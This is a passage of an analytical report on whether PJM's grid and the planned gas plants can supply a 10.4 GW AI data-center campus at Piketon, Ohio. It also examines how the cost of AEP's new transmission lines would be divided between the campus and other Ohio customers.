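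Those percentages refer to rated output, which overstates how much PJM can rely on a plant. PJM therefore gives each kind of plant a credit based on how much it is likely to produce in the hours when the grid is most at risk. For 2026/27 it credited nuclear plants with 95 percent of their rated output, coal plants with 83 percent, combined-cycle gas plants with 74 percent and solar panels that follow the sun with 11 percent. Simple-cycle gas plants got 60 percent, or 78 percent if they could also burn oil.

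Gas plants lose capacity credit mainly because many of them can fail at once in severe cold, when equipment freezes and pipelines run short of gas. During a winter storm in December 2022, PJM lost about 47 GW of generation, most of it gas-fired. The plants planned for Piketon would have the same weakness, especially if they all depended on one pipeline.

For the whole fleet, the average credit was 77.2 percent in 2027/28, according to Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*. PJM combines the average credit with the reserve margin in a single factor, which it multiplies by the forecast peak. For 2028/29 the calculation is

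165,954 MW × 0.9401 ≈ 156,013 MW of accredited capacity.

The factor is below 1 even though PJM wants a 20 percent reserve, because the result is in accredited megawatts. At that year's average credit of about 78 percent, PJM needs plants rated at roughly 199,000 MW in total to get 156,013 MW of accredited capacity.

PJM buys most of this capacity in an auction. Power plant owners promise that their plants will be available throughout the delivery year and receive a daily payment for each accredited megawatt, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. Some utilities arrange their own supply outside the auction.

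### The latest auction

PJM announced the results of its 2028/29 capacity auction on July 14, 2026. The auction secured 138,318 MW, and utilities with their own supply committed another 10,864 MW. Together these give PJM a reserve margin of 14.7 percent.

| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 164,579 MW | 165,954 MW | 171,916 MW |
| Target reserve margin | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
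| Accredited capacity needed | 152,400 MW | 156,013 MW | About 158,700 MW |
| Shortfall after the auction | 6,516 MW | 6,831 MW | Auction planned for December 2026 |
| Price per MW per day | $333.44 | $325.00 | Auction planned for December 2026 |

The price reached the federally approved cap, as it had the year before. The price for 2024/25 was $28.92. PJM accepted 99 percent of the capacity offered, so even with a higher cap it could have bought little more from the plants already in the auction.

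Only 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought came from new plants and improvements to existing ones, even though high prices are supposed to encourage companies to build. PJM held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which is too late to start a combined-cycle plant that takes three and a half years to build. PJM also notes that a price cap can discourage investment.

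PJM's reserve of 14.7 percent would cover an ordinary summer peak in 2028, so the shortfall doesn't mean that PJM expects blackouts. But it would have less spare capacity if extreme weather and plant failures coincided, and the risk of having to cut off customers would exceed its standard of one day in ten years.

### Demand is growing faster than supply

A heat wave in July 2026 threatened to break PJM's summer demand record of 165,563 MW, set in 2006, according to *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026). Demand had barely grown for most of the years in between. PJM now forecasts that its summer peak will grow 3.6 percent a year to about 222 GW by 2036, Utility Dive reported in January. The winter peak could reach nearly 250 GW in 2035/36, according to the American Public Power Association.

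Supply is growing much more slowly than demand. Plants and other resources eligible to serve PJM had a combined rating of 202,288 MW for 2028/29, up about 6,400 MW from 2025/26, or an average of 2,100 MW a year after retirements. PJM's forecast peak demand rises by 5,963 MW between 2028/29 and 2029/30 alone, according to its *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026).

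Plant retirements are hard to predict. In 2023 PJM estimated that about 40 GW of its plants could close by 2030, but high capacity prices have since given owners a reason to keep old plants open or convert them. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reported that the July auction included 2 GW of gas-fired capacity from converted coal plants. Conversions preserve existing supply but may add little to the total.

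Projects totaling 55 GW have cleared PJM's connection queue, nominally more than enough to close the gap. They would provide more than 40 GW of accredited capacity if they were all combined-cycle gas plants, but much less if many were solar farms. Developers also have to find financing, equipment and customers before they build.

The demand forecast is uncertain too. In January PJM cut its forecast for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, partly because it had begun to examine planned data centers more strictly. Utilities have since lowered their own forecasts for large customers. Howland (2026) reported on November 3, in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies had calculated that the 2028/29 shortfall PJM needs to fill could be as small as 630 MW. At PJM's usual ratio, forecast peak load would have to fall by about 6.6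 GW for the shortfall to be that small. Lower forecasts could therefore nearly eliminate the 2028/29 shortage without any new power plants.

### How PJM would count the campus

PJM's current forecast dates from January 2026, before the Department of Energy and AEP announced the campus, and the next is due in January 2027. Twelve utilities, including AEP, presented their expected large customers to PJM on September 29, according to PJM (2026). For the early years of the forecast, PJM now looks for a firm commitment, such as an electric service contract. AEP already describes the campus's load as contracted, so at least part of it should qualify.

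PJM probably won't add the full 10.4 GW to its forecast. PJM (2026) assumes that a large customer takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and then uses 70 percent of its final capacity, unless the utility can support a different figure. At 70 percent, the finished campus would add 7.3 GW. SB Energy and OpenAI may well argue for a higher figure, because AI companies want to keep expensive chips in use.

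The table compares the campus with the wider grid.

| Comparison | Size | The campus's 10.4 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's forecast peak for 2029/30 | 171.9 GW | 6% |
| PJM's forecast summer peak for 2036 | 222 GW | 5% |
| Possible growth in PJM's data center demand by 2038 | 70 GW | 15% |
| AEP's contracted large loads | 84 GW | 12% |
| AEP Ohio's present peak | 8.0 to 10.5 GW | 99% to 130% |

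The 70 GW estimate is PJM's, as reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). AEP Ohio's peak is the least certain figure in the table, because Megaproject, an industry news site, took it from a second-hand account and gives only a wide range. The campus's demand, rounded to 10 GW, would be between 95 and 125 percent of that peak, so even at the top of the range, the campus would need about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's present customers use at their busiest hour.

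AEP's 84 GW covers utilities in several states, including some outside PJM, such as Texas. The total was about 69 GW before the 22 percent jump that Howland reported in October, so the Ohio campus accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase. If all 84 GW were built, AEP's new customers would need about half as much power as PJM supplies at its peak. Many of these projects may shrink or never open, as PJM implies by discounting large customers' projected demand.

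### The balance from 2028 to 2032

PJM's method makes it possible to compare the campus's needs with what its gas plants would contribute. Few of the dates are firm, so the calculation requires several assumptions:

- The campus draws 0.8 GW at the end of 2028, 5.5 GW at the end of 2030 and 10.4 GW at the end of 2032. These figures follow OpenAI's and Nvidia's dates, and the loads for 2029 and 2031 are halfway between them.
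- The campus draws its full contracted load in PJM's most difficult hours.
- Each gigawatt of load requires 0.923 GW of accredited capacity, the factor Rocha-Garrido recommended for 2029/30.
- If the plants are on time, half of the 1.77 GW first plant is running by the end of 2028 and all of it by the end of 2029. The rest of the 9.2 GW opens in equal steps from 2030 to 2032. The developer has published a schedule only for the first plant.
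- PJM credits the gas plants with 79 percent of their rated output. That is the credit implied by its latest price cap, which is $256.75 per rated megawatt and $325 per accredited megawatt for the gas plant that PJM uses as its reference.

| End of year | Campus load | Accredited capacity needed | Gas plants on time, rated | Gas plants on time, accredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.8 GW | 0.7 GW | 0.9 GW | 0.7 GW |
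| 2029 | 3.2 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.8 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2030 | 5.5 GW | 5.1 GW | 4.2 GW | 3.4 GW |
| 2031 | 8.0 GW | 7.4 GW | 6.7 GW | 5.3 GW |
| 2032 | 10.4 GW | 9.6 GW | 9.2 GW | 7.3 GW |

The next table shows the accredited capacity the rest of PJM would have to supply. In the middle case, every gas plant opens two years later than in the table above. In the last case, the first plant opens on time and SoftBank builds no others.

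| End of year | Plants on time | Plants two years late | Only the first plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.0 GW | 0.7 GW | 0.0 GW |
| 2029 | 1.6 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.6 GW |
| 2030 | 1.7 GW | 4.4 GW | 3.7 GW |
| 2031 | 2.1 GW | 6.0 GW | 6.0 GW |
| 2032 | 2.3 GW | 6.2 GW | 8.2 GW |

Even if every plant in the 9.2 GW program were on time, the campus would fall 2.3 GW short in 2032. Covering its own needs by PJM's standard would take about 12.2 GW of gas plants. The 10.2 GW in PJM's joint study would reduce the shortfall to 1.5 GW. If the plants had no backup fuel and PJM used its 2026/27 credits, the 9.2 GW program would leave a shortfall of 3.0 to 3.6 GW, depending on how many of its units were simple-cycle.

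The result depends even more on how much power the data centers use. With 9.2 GW of plants, the campus would break even at a load of about

7.27 GW ÷ 0.923 ≈ 7.9 GW,

or 76 percent of its contract. At PJM's standard assumption of 70 percent, the campus would contribute about half a gigawatt of spare capacity in 2032.

A two-year delay would matter most from 2030, when the campus would need 4.4 GW of accredited capacity from other plants. That is many times the 630 MW that could remain from the 2028/29 shortfall. If SoftBank built only the first plant, the finished campus would need 8.2 GW from elsewhere, which is more than PJM's shortfall in its July auction. OpenAI and SB Energy would probably slow the project long before the gap became that large.

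### What would happen in a shortfall

SB Energy could deliver buildings more slowly. AEP might have the lines ready but agree to serve only part of the contracted load until more power plants opened. In either case, OpenAI would have less computing power, and SB Energy would wait longer for rent.

The campus could also buy power from other plants. This would work well in most hours, because PJM's power plants produce only about half of what they could over a year, but it wouldn't solve the shortage at peak demand. Nearly every plant in the latest auction has already committed its capacity, so a contract between OpenAI and an existing plant would mostly leave less for other customers. A contract would help if it led to a new plant or kept one from retiring.

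If supply still ran short during extreme weather, PJM would first call on customers it pays to use less power. They offered 7,714 MW of reductions in the July auction. PJM could also import power and lower the voltage slightly to reduce demand. As a last step, it would order utilities to disconnect customers, usually in rotation.

DiGangi reported that during the July heat wave, PJM had approval to cut power to data centers and other large customers "as a last resort". An operator would have to reduce the power use of a campus this size gradually, because a sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid. PJM (2026) reported that on July 22, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in its region unexpectedly switched to their own generators after a routine transmission fault. The drop affected voltage and frequency across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern United States.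 The whole Piketon campus would be more than two and a half times as large as those data centers combined.

### Rules for data centers that don't bring their own supply

Howland (2026), in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*, reported in July that PJM's board had paired a purchase of new supply with its plan to let data centers connect without new generation if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage.

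When FERC rejected the cutoff plan in October, it kept only two small pieces, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). The Piketon campus could spend several years with much more load than generation, and the rejected rule might have made it one of the first to have its power cut during those years. Without such a rule, the order of cuts depends on state policy, AEP's contract with the campus and any emergency powers that PJM obtains.

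Other federal rules give large customers a reason to limit what they take from the grid. FERC has required PJM to offer new transmission services to customers that share a site with a power plant, according to the National Law Review. A customer with "firm contract demand" service reserves a fixed amount of grid supply and must stay within it. PJM can interrupt the supply of a customer with "non-firm contract demand" service. An interim service lets a customer connect early but take power only when the grid has room.

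If the gas plants connect at the campus, it could reserve 2.5 GW from the grid, for example, and produce the rest on site. That reserve would cover the loss of a large turbine on a hot afternoon but not a pipeline failure. AEP's plan for three high-voltage lines suggests that SB Energy wants much more protection. If the plants connect at Gavin, 50 miles away, the campus might not qualify for these services.

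FERC's June orders also required PJM and other grid operators to report within 30 days on whether they had enough generation for existing and new large customers, according to the law firm White & Case. Howland reported that when the operators proposed changes in November, PJM focused on its joint one-year study, while others focused on flexible loads and on rules for customers that bring their own capacity.

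A separate PJM proposal from November 16 addresses what happened in July by requiring data centers to stay connected through ordinary transmission faults. This would make a campus like PORTS-Pike safer for its neighbors but would not increase the supply of power.

### PJM's emergency purchase of new supply

PJM wants to fill the 2028/29 shortfall with a one-time purchase called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. It had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21, but FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about who would pay. PJM then postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

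PJM (2026) filed an amended version on October 29. PJM would open bidding on March 1, 2027, close it on March 28 and publish the results on May 10. Contracts could last up to 15 years. PJM would pay no more than $555 per megawatt per day on average, 71 percent above the price in the July auction.

A long contract is useful to a developer because a lender can count on the income. At the maximum average price, 15 years of payments would total

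$555 × 365 × 15 ≈ $3.04 million per accredited megawatt.

At a 79 percent credit, that is about $2,400 for each kilowatt of a gas plant's rated output. NextEra's chief executive gave about the same figure for the cost of building a new gas plant in 2025. The payments arrive over many years and the plant has to cover interest, but it would also earn money from selling electricity. The offer should therefore support some new plants, though probably not ones as expensive as those in the Ohio program, which would cost about $3,620 per kilowatt.

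The purchase would help Piketon only indirectly. PJM designed the purchase around the demand expected in 2028/29, when the campus will need 800 MW. The later stages of the campus would come after that. PJM also plans to buy less if large customers sign their own contracts with qualifying suppliers, so a firm contract between the campus and the first gas plant could reduce the purchase if the plant qualified.

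State consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor want PJM to go further. In November they asked it to delay the December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars. Removing data centers would shrink the amount that PJM has to buy, but the data centers would still draw power once they opened. The change would protect other customers' supply only if data centers also had to bring new plants or cut their use in a shortage. FERC has just rejected PJM's main plan for requiring those cuts.

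### The campus's promise to cut its use

SB Energy has promised that the campus will cut its power use or supply backup power in emergencies. The Department of Energy, which announced the pledge, has not published how large the reduction would be, how quickly the campus would have to respond, how long the reduction would last or what the penalty would be for breaking the pledge.

A specific commitment from the campus to cut its load in PJM's worst hours could be very valuable. If the gas plants are on time, the campus would need to cut about 2.5 GW in those hours, roughly a quarter of its load, to close its 2.3 GW capacity gap in 2032. If the plants are two years late, it would need to cut 6.8 GW, or about two-thirds of its load. A campus that could shut down completely on request would provide more relief than all the customers that offered reductions in PJM's July auction combined.

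These cuts might cost OpenAI fairly little computing time. In the worst case of a September study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year. If each event lasted six hours and the campus shut down for all of them, it would lose

13 × 6 = 78 hours, or 0.9 percent of the year.

Operators can save the state of an AI training run and resume it later, so they can pause training more easily than most factories can pause production. Services that answer users' questions are harder to interrupt, although OpenAI could move some of that work to data centers in other regions. Interruptions would also cost more if the computers took several hours to return to normal after each one.

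Supplying backup power would require equipment as well as a contract. Batteries could support the grid for a few hours. Diesel generators could run longer but would add to local air pollution, and their permits might limit how often they run. The developers have not published a plan for batteries or generators at the scale of the campus's load.

PJM would need an enforceable agreement before it could safely buy less capacity for the campus, because grid operators can't rely on a press release during a storm. One option is to register the campus's reduction in power use as demand response, which pays customers for being ready to cut their use and penalizes them if they don't. PJM's amended emergency purchase also recognizes customers that commit to reducing their peak use for at least five years.

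### Spare power or a drain on the region

The Department of Energy expects the campus to lower the region's energy costs because SB Energy has promised to share its excess generation and transmission capacity. The campus would sometimes have surplus power. If all 9.2 GW of gas plants were running and the data centers used 70 percent of their contracted load, 1.9 GW would be available for others. The new transmission lines could also carry power for other customers when the campus wasn't using their full capacity.

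Critics doubt that the plants will be ready when the data centers need them. Latitude Media considers it very unlikely that PJM could supply the full load instead, because its market is already so short of capacity. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission hired the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics to model PJM's supply and demand over the next decade, and the resulting study supports that concern. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reports that PJM's reliability could begin to fail by 2030, the year Nvidia expects the ninth building to open. In the study's worst case, reliability is more than 100 times worse than PJM's standard, but that case is one of several scenarios and not a forecast.

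The critics have the better case for 2029 and 2030. The data centers' load could grow faster than the gas plants' capacity even if both stayed on schedule, and the plants are more likely to be late because most have no permits or construction financing. By 2032 the Department of Energy could be right, provided SoftBank finishes all the plants and the campus either uses less than about 7.9 GW or reliably cuts its use when PJM asks.

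A steady load also creates problems outside the peak. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, told a FERC conference in October that data centers' nearly constant use makes the usual maintenance seasons, spring and autumn, harder to manage (PJM, 2026). If the campus kept drawing 10 GW while some of its own turbines were down for repairs, other plant owners would have less room to schedule their own repairs.

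Some analysts think PJM overstates how much capacity it needs. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt PJM's reserve model and concluded that errors in it had cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy data and forecasts, and PJM's planners would have to test the rebuilt model against the original. If the analysts are right, existing plants could support more of the campus than PJM's method suggests. Correcting the model might remove a gap of 1 or 2 GW, but could hardly make up for 7.4 GW of gas plants that SoftBank never built.

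## Who pays, and what Ohio customers risk

OpenAI, SB Energy, AEP Ohio and the Department of Energy have all promised that other customers will not pay for the campus. Ohio regulators have binding rules that make data centers pay for much of the local grid they use. But the contract for the $4.2 billion of new transmission lines is not public. The campus could also raise wholesale electricity prices if it opens before its power plants do, even if SB Energy pays for every line.

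### What each party has promised

OpenAI makes the broadest promise about the lines, saying SB Energy will pay the full cost of the lines and grid upgrades the data center needs, with none of it shifted to customers in Ohio or the wider region. AEP Ohio more cautiously says SB Energy is committed to paying for the $4.2 billion of transmission "to help avoid increases to transmission rates for Ohio residents". That commitment is for a set sum rather than the full cost, and it leaves out businesses and AEP's customers in other states. If the lines cost 20 percent more than planned, SB Energy would owe the extra $840 million under OpenAI's version, but AEP Ohio's version doesn't specify who would pay it.

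The Department of Energy wrote in March that SB Energy and AEP "will agree to a dedicated data center rate structure" under which the project pays for both the power plants and the lines. The future tense suggests that the companies had not yet settled the terms.

The department presents these commitments as a way to fulfill the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 4, 2026. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), companies that sign will build, bring or buy the generation they need and pay for new power delivery equipment. They will also "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. The proclamation contains no penalty for breaking the pledge.

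The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) names seven signatories: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. SB Energy is not among them, although it is probably the company that will owe AEP money for the lines.

### How the cost of a line normally reaches bills

A utility usually builds a line with its own and borrowed money, then recovers the cost from customers over several decades. Each year's charge covers part of the construction cost, interest, a profit that regulators allow, taxes and maintenance. For a new line, 12 percent of the construction cost is a reasonable assumption for the annual total. The Piketon lines would then cost

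$4.2 billion × 0.12 ≈ $504 million a year.

AEP Ohio has about 1.5 million customers. If they covered the whole amount, they would pay an average of $336 a year each, with households paying less and factories far more.

PJM normally charges the cost of a local project to all customers in the utility's zone, roughly in proportion to their demand at the peak. AEP's zone covers parts of several states, but the problem is easier to see if we assume that AEP Ohio's customers alone share the cost and that their peak without the campus is 8.0 to 10.5 GW. While the campus drew only 800 MW, other customers would pay more than 90 percent of the cost of the lines AEP built for it. If the campus drew 10.4 GW, it would pay 50 to 57 percent.

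Those shares don't account for the part of AEP's existing network costs that the campus would also pay, which would reduce other customers' share. Even under the ordinary rules, a large customer that arrives on time and stays for decades can lower other people's transmission bills. Other customers are at risk if it arrives late, uses less power than it asked for or leaves early. Under the state agreement approach that Ohio requested, Ohio customers would be the most likely to pay if SB Energy did not.

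Some costs are also hard to trace to one customer. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports an expert's view that local equipment is fairly easy to connect to a particular data center, but that it is harder to tell who benefits from regional upgrades. Monza, the station planned for the first 800 MW, is local equipment that can easily be connected to the campus. If PJM required a stronger circuit breaker 60 miles away because of the campus, that cost would be harder to assign, since the breaker would also serve other customers.

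Virginia regulators started with the easy cases, ordering the utility Dominion to assign some transmission costs directly to data centers, according to *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers* (DiGangi, 2026). They may later consider whether to do the same for equipment farther from the customer.

### What "customer-funded" could mean

AEP Ohio describes the Piketon lines as "Customer-Funded Project Work" but doesn't publish the contract terms. The phrase could describe several arrangements, and the risk to other customers would depend heavily on which one applies.

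SB Energy could pay AEP before or during construction. AEP would earn no profit on that money, and other customers would owe little beyond future maintenance and replacement. This option would protect those customers best, but SB Energy had only $997 million in unrestricted cash at the end of September, less than a quarter of the cost. It would have to borrow most of the money or get it from SoftBank.

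AEP could instead finance the lines and hold a deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from SoftBank as security, which it would draw on if SB Energy failed to pay. The protection would depend on the size of the security and how soon AEP had to return it.

AEP could also finance the lines and recover the cost through a long-term charge on SB Energy's bill. This is the most likely arrangement, perhaps combined with a deposit. The Department of Energy's term "rate structure" suggests a continuing charge, as does AEP Ohio's plan to explain its "cost-recovery approach" in later regulatory filings. AEP has a reason to prefer this arrangement, because utilities earn a profit on money they invest themselves. Howland reported that the company raised its five-year investment plan to $100 billion in October, partly to fund generation and transmission for data centers.

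The table compares the arrangements in two bad outcomes. It assumes that AEP recovers the construction cost evenly over 40 years and that SB Energy's contract lasts 12 years. The campus draws 5.5 GW with nine buildings.

| Arrangement | SB Energy stops after nine buildings | The campus closes when the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Payment up front | SB Energy has already paid for the lines AEP built | Other customers may pay for maintenance |
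| Deposit or guarantee | AEP can recover up to the amount of the security | AEP is protected only if it still holds the security |
| Fixed annual charge | SB Energy still owes the full $504 million a year | About $2.9 billion of the cost remains |
| Charge per megawatt used, set for 10.4 GW | About $237 million a year is missing | About $2.9 billion of the cost remains |

The cost of the lines would not fall in proportion to the size of the campus, because AEP would need two of the three lines to supply even nine buildings reliably. A fixed charge is therefore much safer for other customers than a charge based on use.

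If OpenAI left, SB Energy would presumably still owe AEP under its contract, but it would have lost the rent it needed to make those payments. Nvidia's guarantee might cover some of the cost, but not if OpenAI had used its termination rights to end the leases. AEP's shareholders could absorb the rest, or AEP could ask regulators to let it charge other customers. In New Jersey, for example, customers still owe reasonable costs for power lines the state canceled.

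AEP would have a fair argument for sharing the cost among customers if others were using the lines by then. The Department of Energy has already written that the investment will "benefit all ratepayers in the region". That is meant as reassurance, but it could also support AEP's argument, because regulators commonly justify spreading the cost of a line on the grounds that its benefits are widespread.

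### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

A tariff sets the prices and terms a utility must apply to a group of customers. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator voted 5 to 0 to approve one for AEP Ohio's data center customers, according to its minutes (PUCO, 2025). The tariff applies to new or expanded data centers above 25 MW (JD Supra, *Regulating the Surge*).

The main protection is a minimum bill. Utility Dive reports that AEP Ohio calculates it from either the customer's contracted capacity or its highest monthly demand in the past 11 months. The minimum is up to 85 percent of contracted capacity, compared with 65 percent under the earlier tariff, according to the law firm Vorys. The tariff measures demand, in kilowatts, although AEP describes the minimum as paying for 85 percent of the "energy" a customer signs up for. The minimum bill protects other customers from the cost of unused wires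 but does not pay for power plants, because AEP Ohio's customers buy their electricity separately.

A contract lasts up to 12 years, with as many as four for the data center to increase its demand and at least eight afterward. According to Vorys, customers must post collateral unless they have credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, plus cash worth more than ten times the collateral. SB Energy's $997 million would meet the cash requirement only for collateral below about $100 million. A financial sponsor such as SoftBank could post the collateral instead if it also signed the contract.

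A customer can leave early by paying an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges, but only after an initial period that Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* puts at eight years. A customer that left at the first opportunity would still pay for 11 of the contract's 12 years.

### A minimum bill for 800 megawatts

After the first four years, a customer with a contract for 800 MW would pay for at least

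800 MW × 0.85 = 680 MW.

If its highest demand in a month was 560 MW, it would still pay for 680 MW, and if demand reached 760 MW, it would pay for 760 MW.

The minimum for the first four years is less clear. Data Center Frontier reports steps of 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of the contracted load. These could be the minimums themselves or the share of the contracted load to which the 85 percent minimum applies each year.

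| Year | Step | Minimum if 85% applies to each step | Minimum if the step is the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 340 MW | 400 MW |
| 2 | 65% | 442 MW | 520 MW |
| 3 | 80% | 544 MW | 640 MW |
| 4 | 90% | 612 MW | 720 MW |
| 5 to 12 | 100% | 680 MW | 680 MW |

The first reading is more plausible, because under the second the minimum would fall in year 5, just as the data center reached full size.

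The bill depends on AEP Ohio's current rates. At an illustrative $5 per kilowatt per month, 680 MW would cost $3.4 million a month, or about $41 million a year, and the exit fee would be about $122 million. Minimum payments over all 12 years would total roughly $443 million on the first reading, nearly three times the $156.6 million cost of Monza and its lines. However, those payments also have to cover the customer's share of the wider network.

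The tariff would work less well for the whole campus, because the later stages need about $439 of new transmission per kilowatt of demand, compared with $196 for the first stage. The minimum billed demand would be 8.84 GW, which at the same rate would bring in $530 million a year. The new lines would cost about $504 million a year, leaving about $26 million for the rest of AEP's network.

### Whether the campus comes under the tariff

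The campus is in AEP Ohio's territory and far above the 25 MW threshold, so the tariff should apply unless regulators approve a special contract, which Ohio law lets a utility and a large customer propose.

A special contract, or at least an additional agreement for the lines, seems likely, because SB Energy and AEP would not have needed to "agree to" a rate structure that had been in force since 2025. PUCO also designed the tariff for a different problem, which Commissioner Dennis Deters called "a challenge specific to central Ohio's rapid data center growth". Piketon is about 60 miles south of Columbus.

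A special contract could protect other customers better than the tariff if it included a fixed charge for the lines and lasted longer. AEP told investors in its second-quarter 2026 report that its newer tariffs elsewhere include contracts of up to 20 years and minimum payments of 80 to 90 percent. A 20-year contract would match the length of OpenAI's leases. But a special contract could also be weaker than the tariff, and other customers cannot compare them until AEP Ohio files the contract's terms.

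Another PUCO order covers customers that lose their electricity supplier. Households that don't choose a supplier get default service, which AEP Ohio buys for them in auctions. Bidders might charge more to cover the risk of a huge data center suddenly joining default service. PUCO now requires data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning to it, and AEP Ohio must buy their power separately and charge them the entire cost. These rules would matter at Piketon if the gas plants were late or a supply contract failed.

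### Who pays for the power plants

The gas plants pose less direct risk to Ohio electric bills than the lines do. AEP Ohio is not building the plants, so it has no construction costs for them to recover from its customers. If the plants lose money, the company that owns them and Japan, which is financing them, should bear the loss first. Since the US government would reportedly own that company, federal taxpayers could also bear some of the loss.

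Describing the supply plan to manufacturers in August, SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, said, "We're going to generate an electron for an electron", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). He added that the company would pay for all the project's transmission itself. SB Energy doesn't expect to own or operate the power plants, so keeping the generation promise also depends on whoever does.

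It also matters whether Sathe meant every hour or a yearly total. The plants cannot cover the campus's full load every hour. But running at 90 percent of their 9.2 GW capacity, they would generate enough electricity over a year if the campus drew an average of 8.3 GW or less.

### How the campus could raise wholesale prices

In PJM's energy market, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment generally sets the price for every plant in the area. Suppose PJM can meet the first 100 GW of demand at $30 per megawatt-hour, and the next plants cost $35. If a new data center raises demand from 99 to 101 GW, the price rises to $35 for everyone. The existing customers then pay

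99,000 megawatt-hours × $5 = $495,000

more each hour, although the data center may have paid for its own wires and electricity. Many customers have fixed-price contracts and would notice only when they renewed.

The capacity market has a similar effect. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated what the three auctions for June 2025 through May 2028 would have cost without data centers. It attributed about $23 billion, nearly half the total cost, to data centers that were already running or that utilities expected.

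The campus cannot push the capacity price above PJM's cap while the cap lasts, but it could keep the price near the cap for longer. If the campus raised the price by $50 per megawatt per day for a year, PJM's customers would pay about $2.5 billion more, based on the amount of capacity PJM bought in July. A household that needs 2.4 kilowatts at the busiest hour would pay around $41 of that.

Prices can also rise before a data center opens, because PJM buys capacity according to forecasts. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* reports that critics doubt Ohio's very high forecasts, which rely on ambitious data center plans. At the July price, each gigawatt of forecast demand would add about $110 million a year to PJM's capacity purchases if enough plants were available. If the demand doesn't appear, other customers will have paid for capacity they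 didn't need. AEP warns investors that data center demand "may not materialize as expected" and that this could affect its cost recovery.

New plants push prices down. In the energy market example, adding 2 GW of plants that cost $30 or less to run would bring the price back down. An efficient gas plant at Piketon could therefore lower prices whenever it produced more than the campus used. The order in which the plants and data centers open matters most. If the data centers opened on time and the plants two years late, other customers could pay higher prices in 2029 and 2030 and see lower ones only later, if at all.

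PUCO's tariff can't prevent these increases. Ohio customers buy electricity from a regional market, so a data center in Virginia could also raise their bills, whatever happens at Piketon.

### What manufacturers and consumer advocates want

Lindsey Short, who directs energy policy at the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, asked in April whether the customer that needs the Piketon line would pay the line's full cost, or whether the cost would "eventually" be added to everyone else's bills. The association wants clear answers before AEP commits more money. Large factories have good reason to worry, because their transmission charges depend heavily on how much power they use during peak demand.

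AEP Ohio's president, Marc Reitter, had said in March that the plan protects customers from the costs of the new infrastructure. Sathe gave his assurance at the association's conference. Both replies address who is supposed to pay, but Short's question also covers what happens if the project later shrinks or SB Energy cannot pay. The answer to that can be found only in the contract.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has opposed one existing protection, the data center tariff. In *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025), it called the tariff discriminatory and poorly supported by evidence, and warned that it would discourage investment. The association's two positions are compatible if its main fear is that regulators will apply similar terms to factories. Still, without special terms for large customers, the cost shift Short describes would be more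 likely.

The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, joined AEP, PUCO's staff and others in the settlement behind the tariff because it would help shield households and small businesses, according to the office's *Data Center Costs*. Power suppliers to Ohio's cooperatives and municipal utilities also backed it, citing "significant transmission cost shifting risks", the American Public Power Association reports.

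The Consumers' Counsel disagrees with AEP about oversight and has complained to FERC about local transmission. The concern behind that complaint applies at Piketon even if SB Energy pays for construction. If AEP built more than the campus needed, other customers could end up paying for maintenance, and SB Energy would have less money to meet its other obligations.

### Which commitments are binding

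| Commitment | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bills, collateral and exit fees for data centers | PUCO order, July 2025 | Binding, unless PUCO approves a special contract for the campus |
| Separate purchases of default power for data centers | PUCO order, 2026 | Binding on AEP Ohio |
| Electric service for 10.4 GW | AEP's statements to investors | Contracted, according to AEP, with terms not public |
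| SB Energy pays for the $4.2 billion of lines | Announcements by all four parties | Possibly in a contract, but not public |
| A dedicated rate structure | Department of Energy announcement | Promised for the future |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | White House proclamation | Voluntary, and SB Energy did not sign |
| Generation to match the campus's use | Sathe's speech | Not known to be binding |
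| Surplus power for other customers | Department of Energy announcement | Not known to be binding |

PUCO could use AEP Ohio's promised filing on cost recovery to make the promise about the lines enforceable. The strongest terms would require SB Energy to pay a fixed amount that covers overruns and doesn't fall if the campus shrinks, and to provide enough security to cover what AEP has spent but not yet recovered. PUCO would need to settle those terms before AEP starts building the Gavin line, which AEP plans to do in early 2027.
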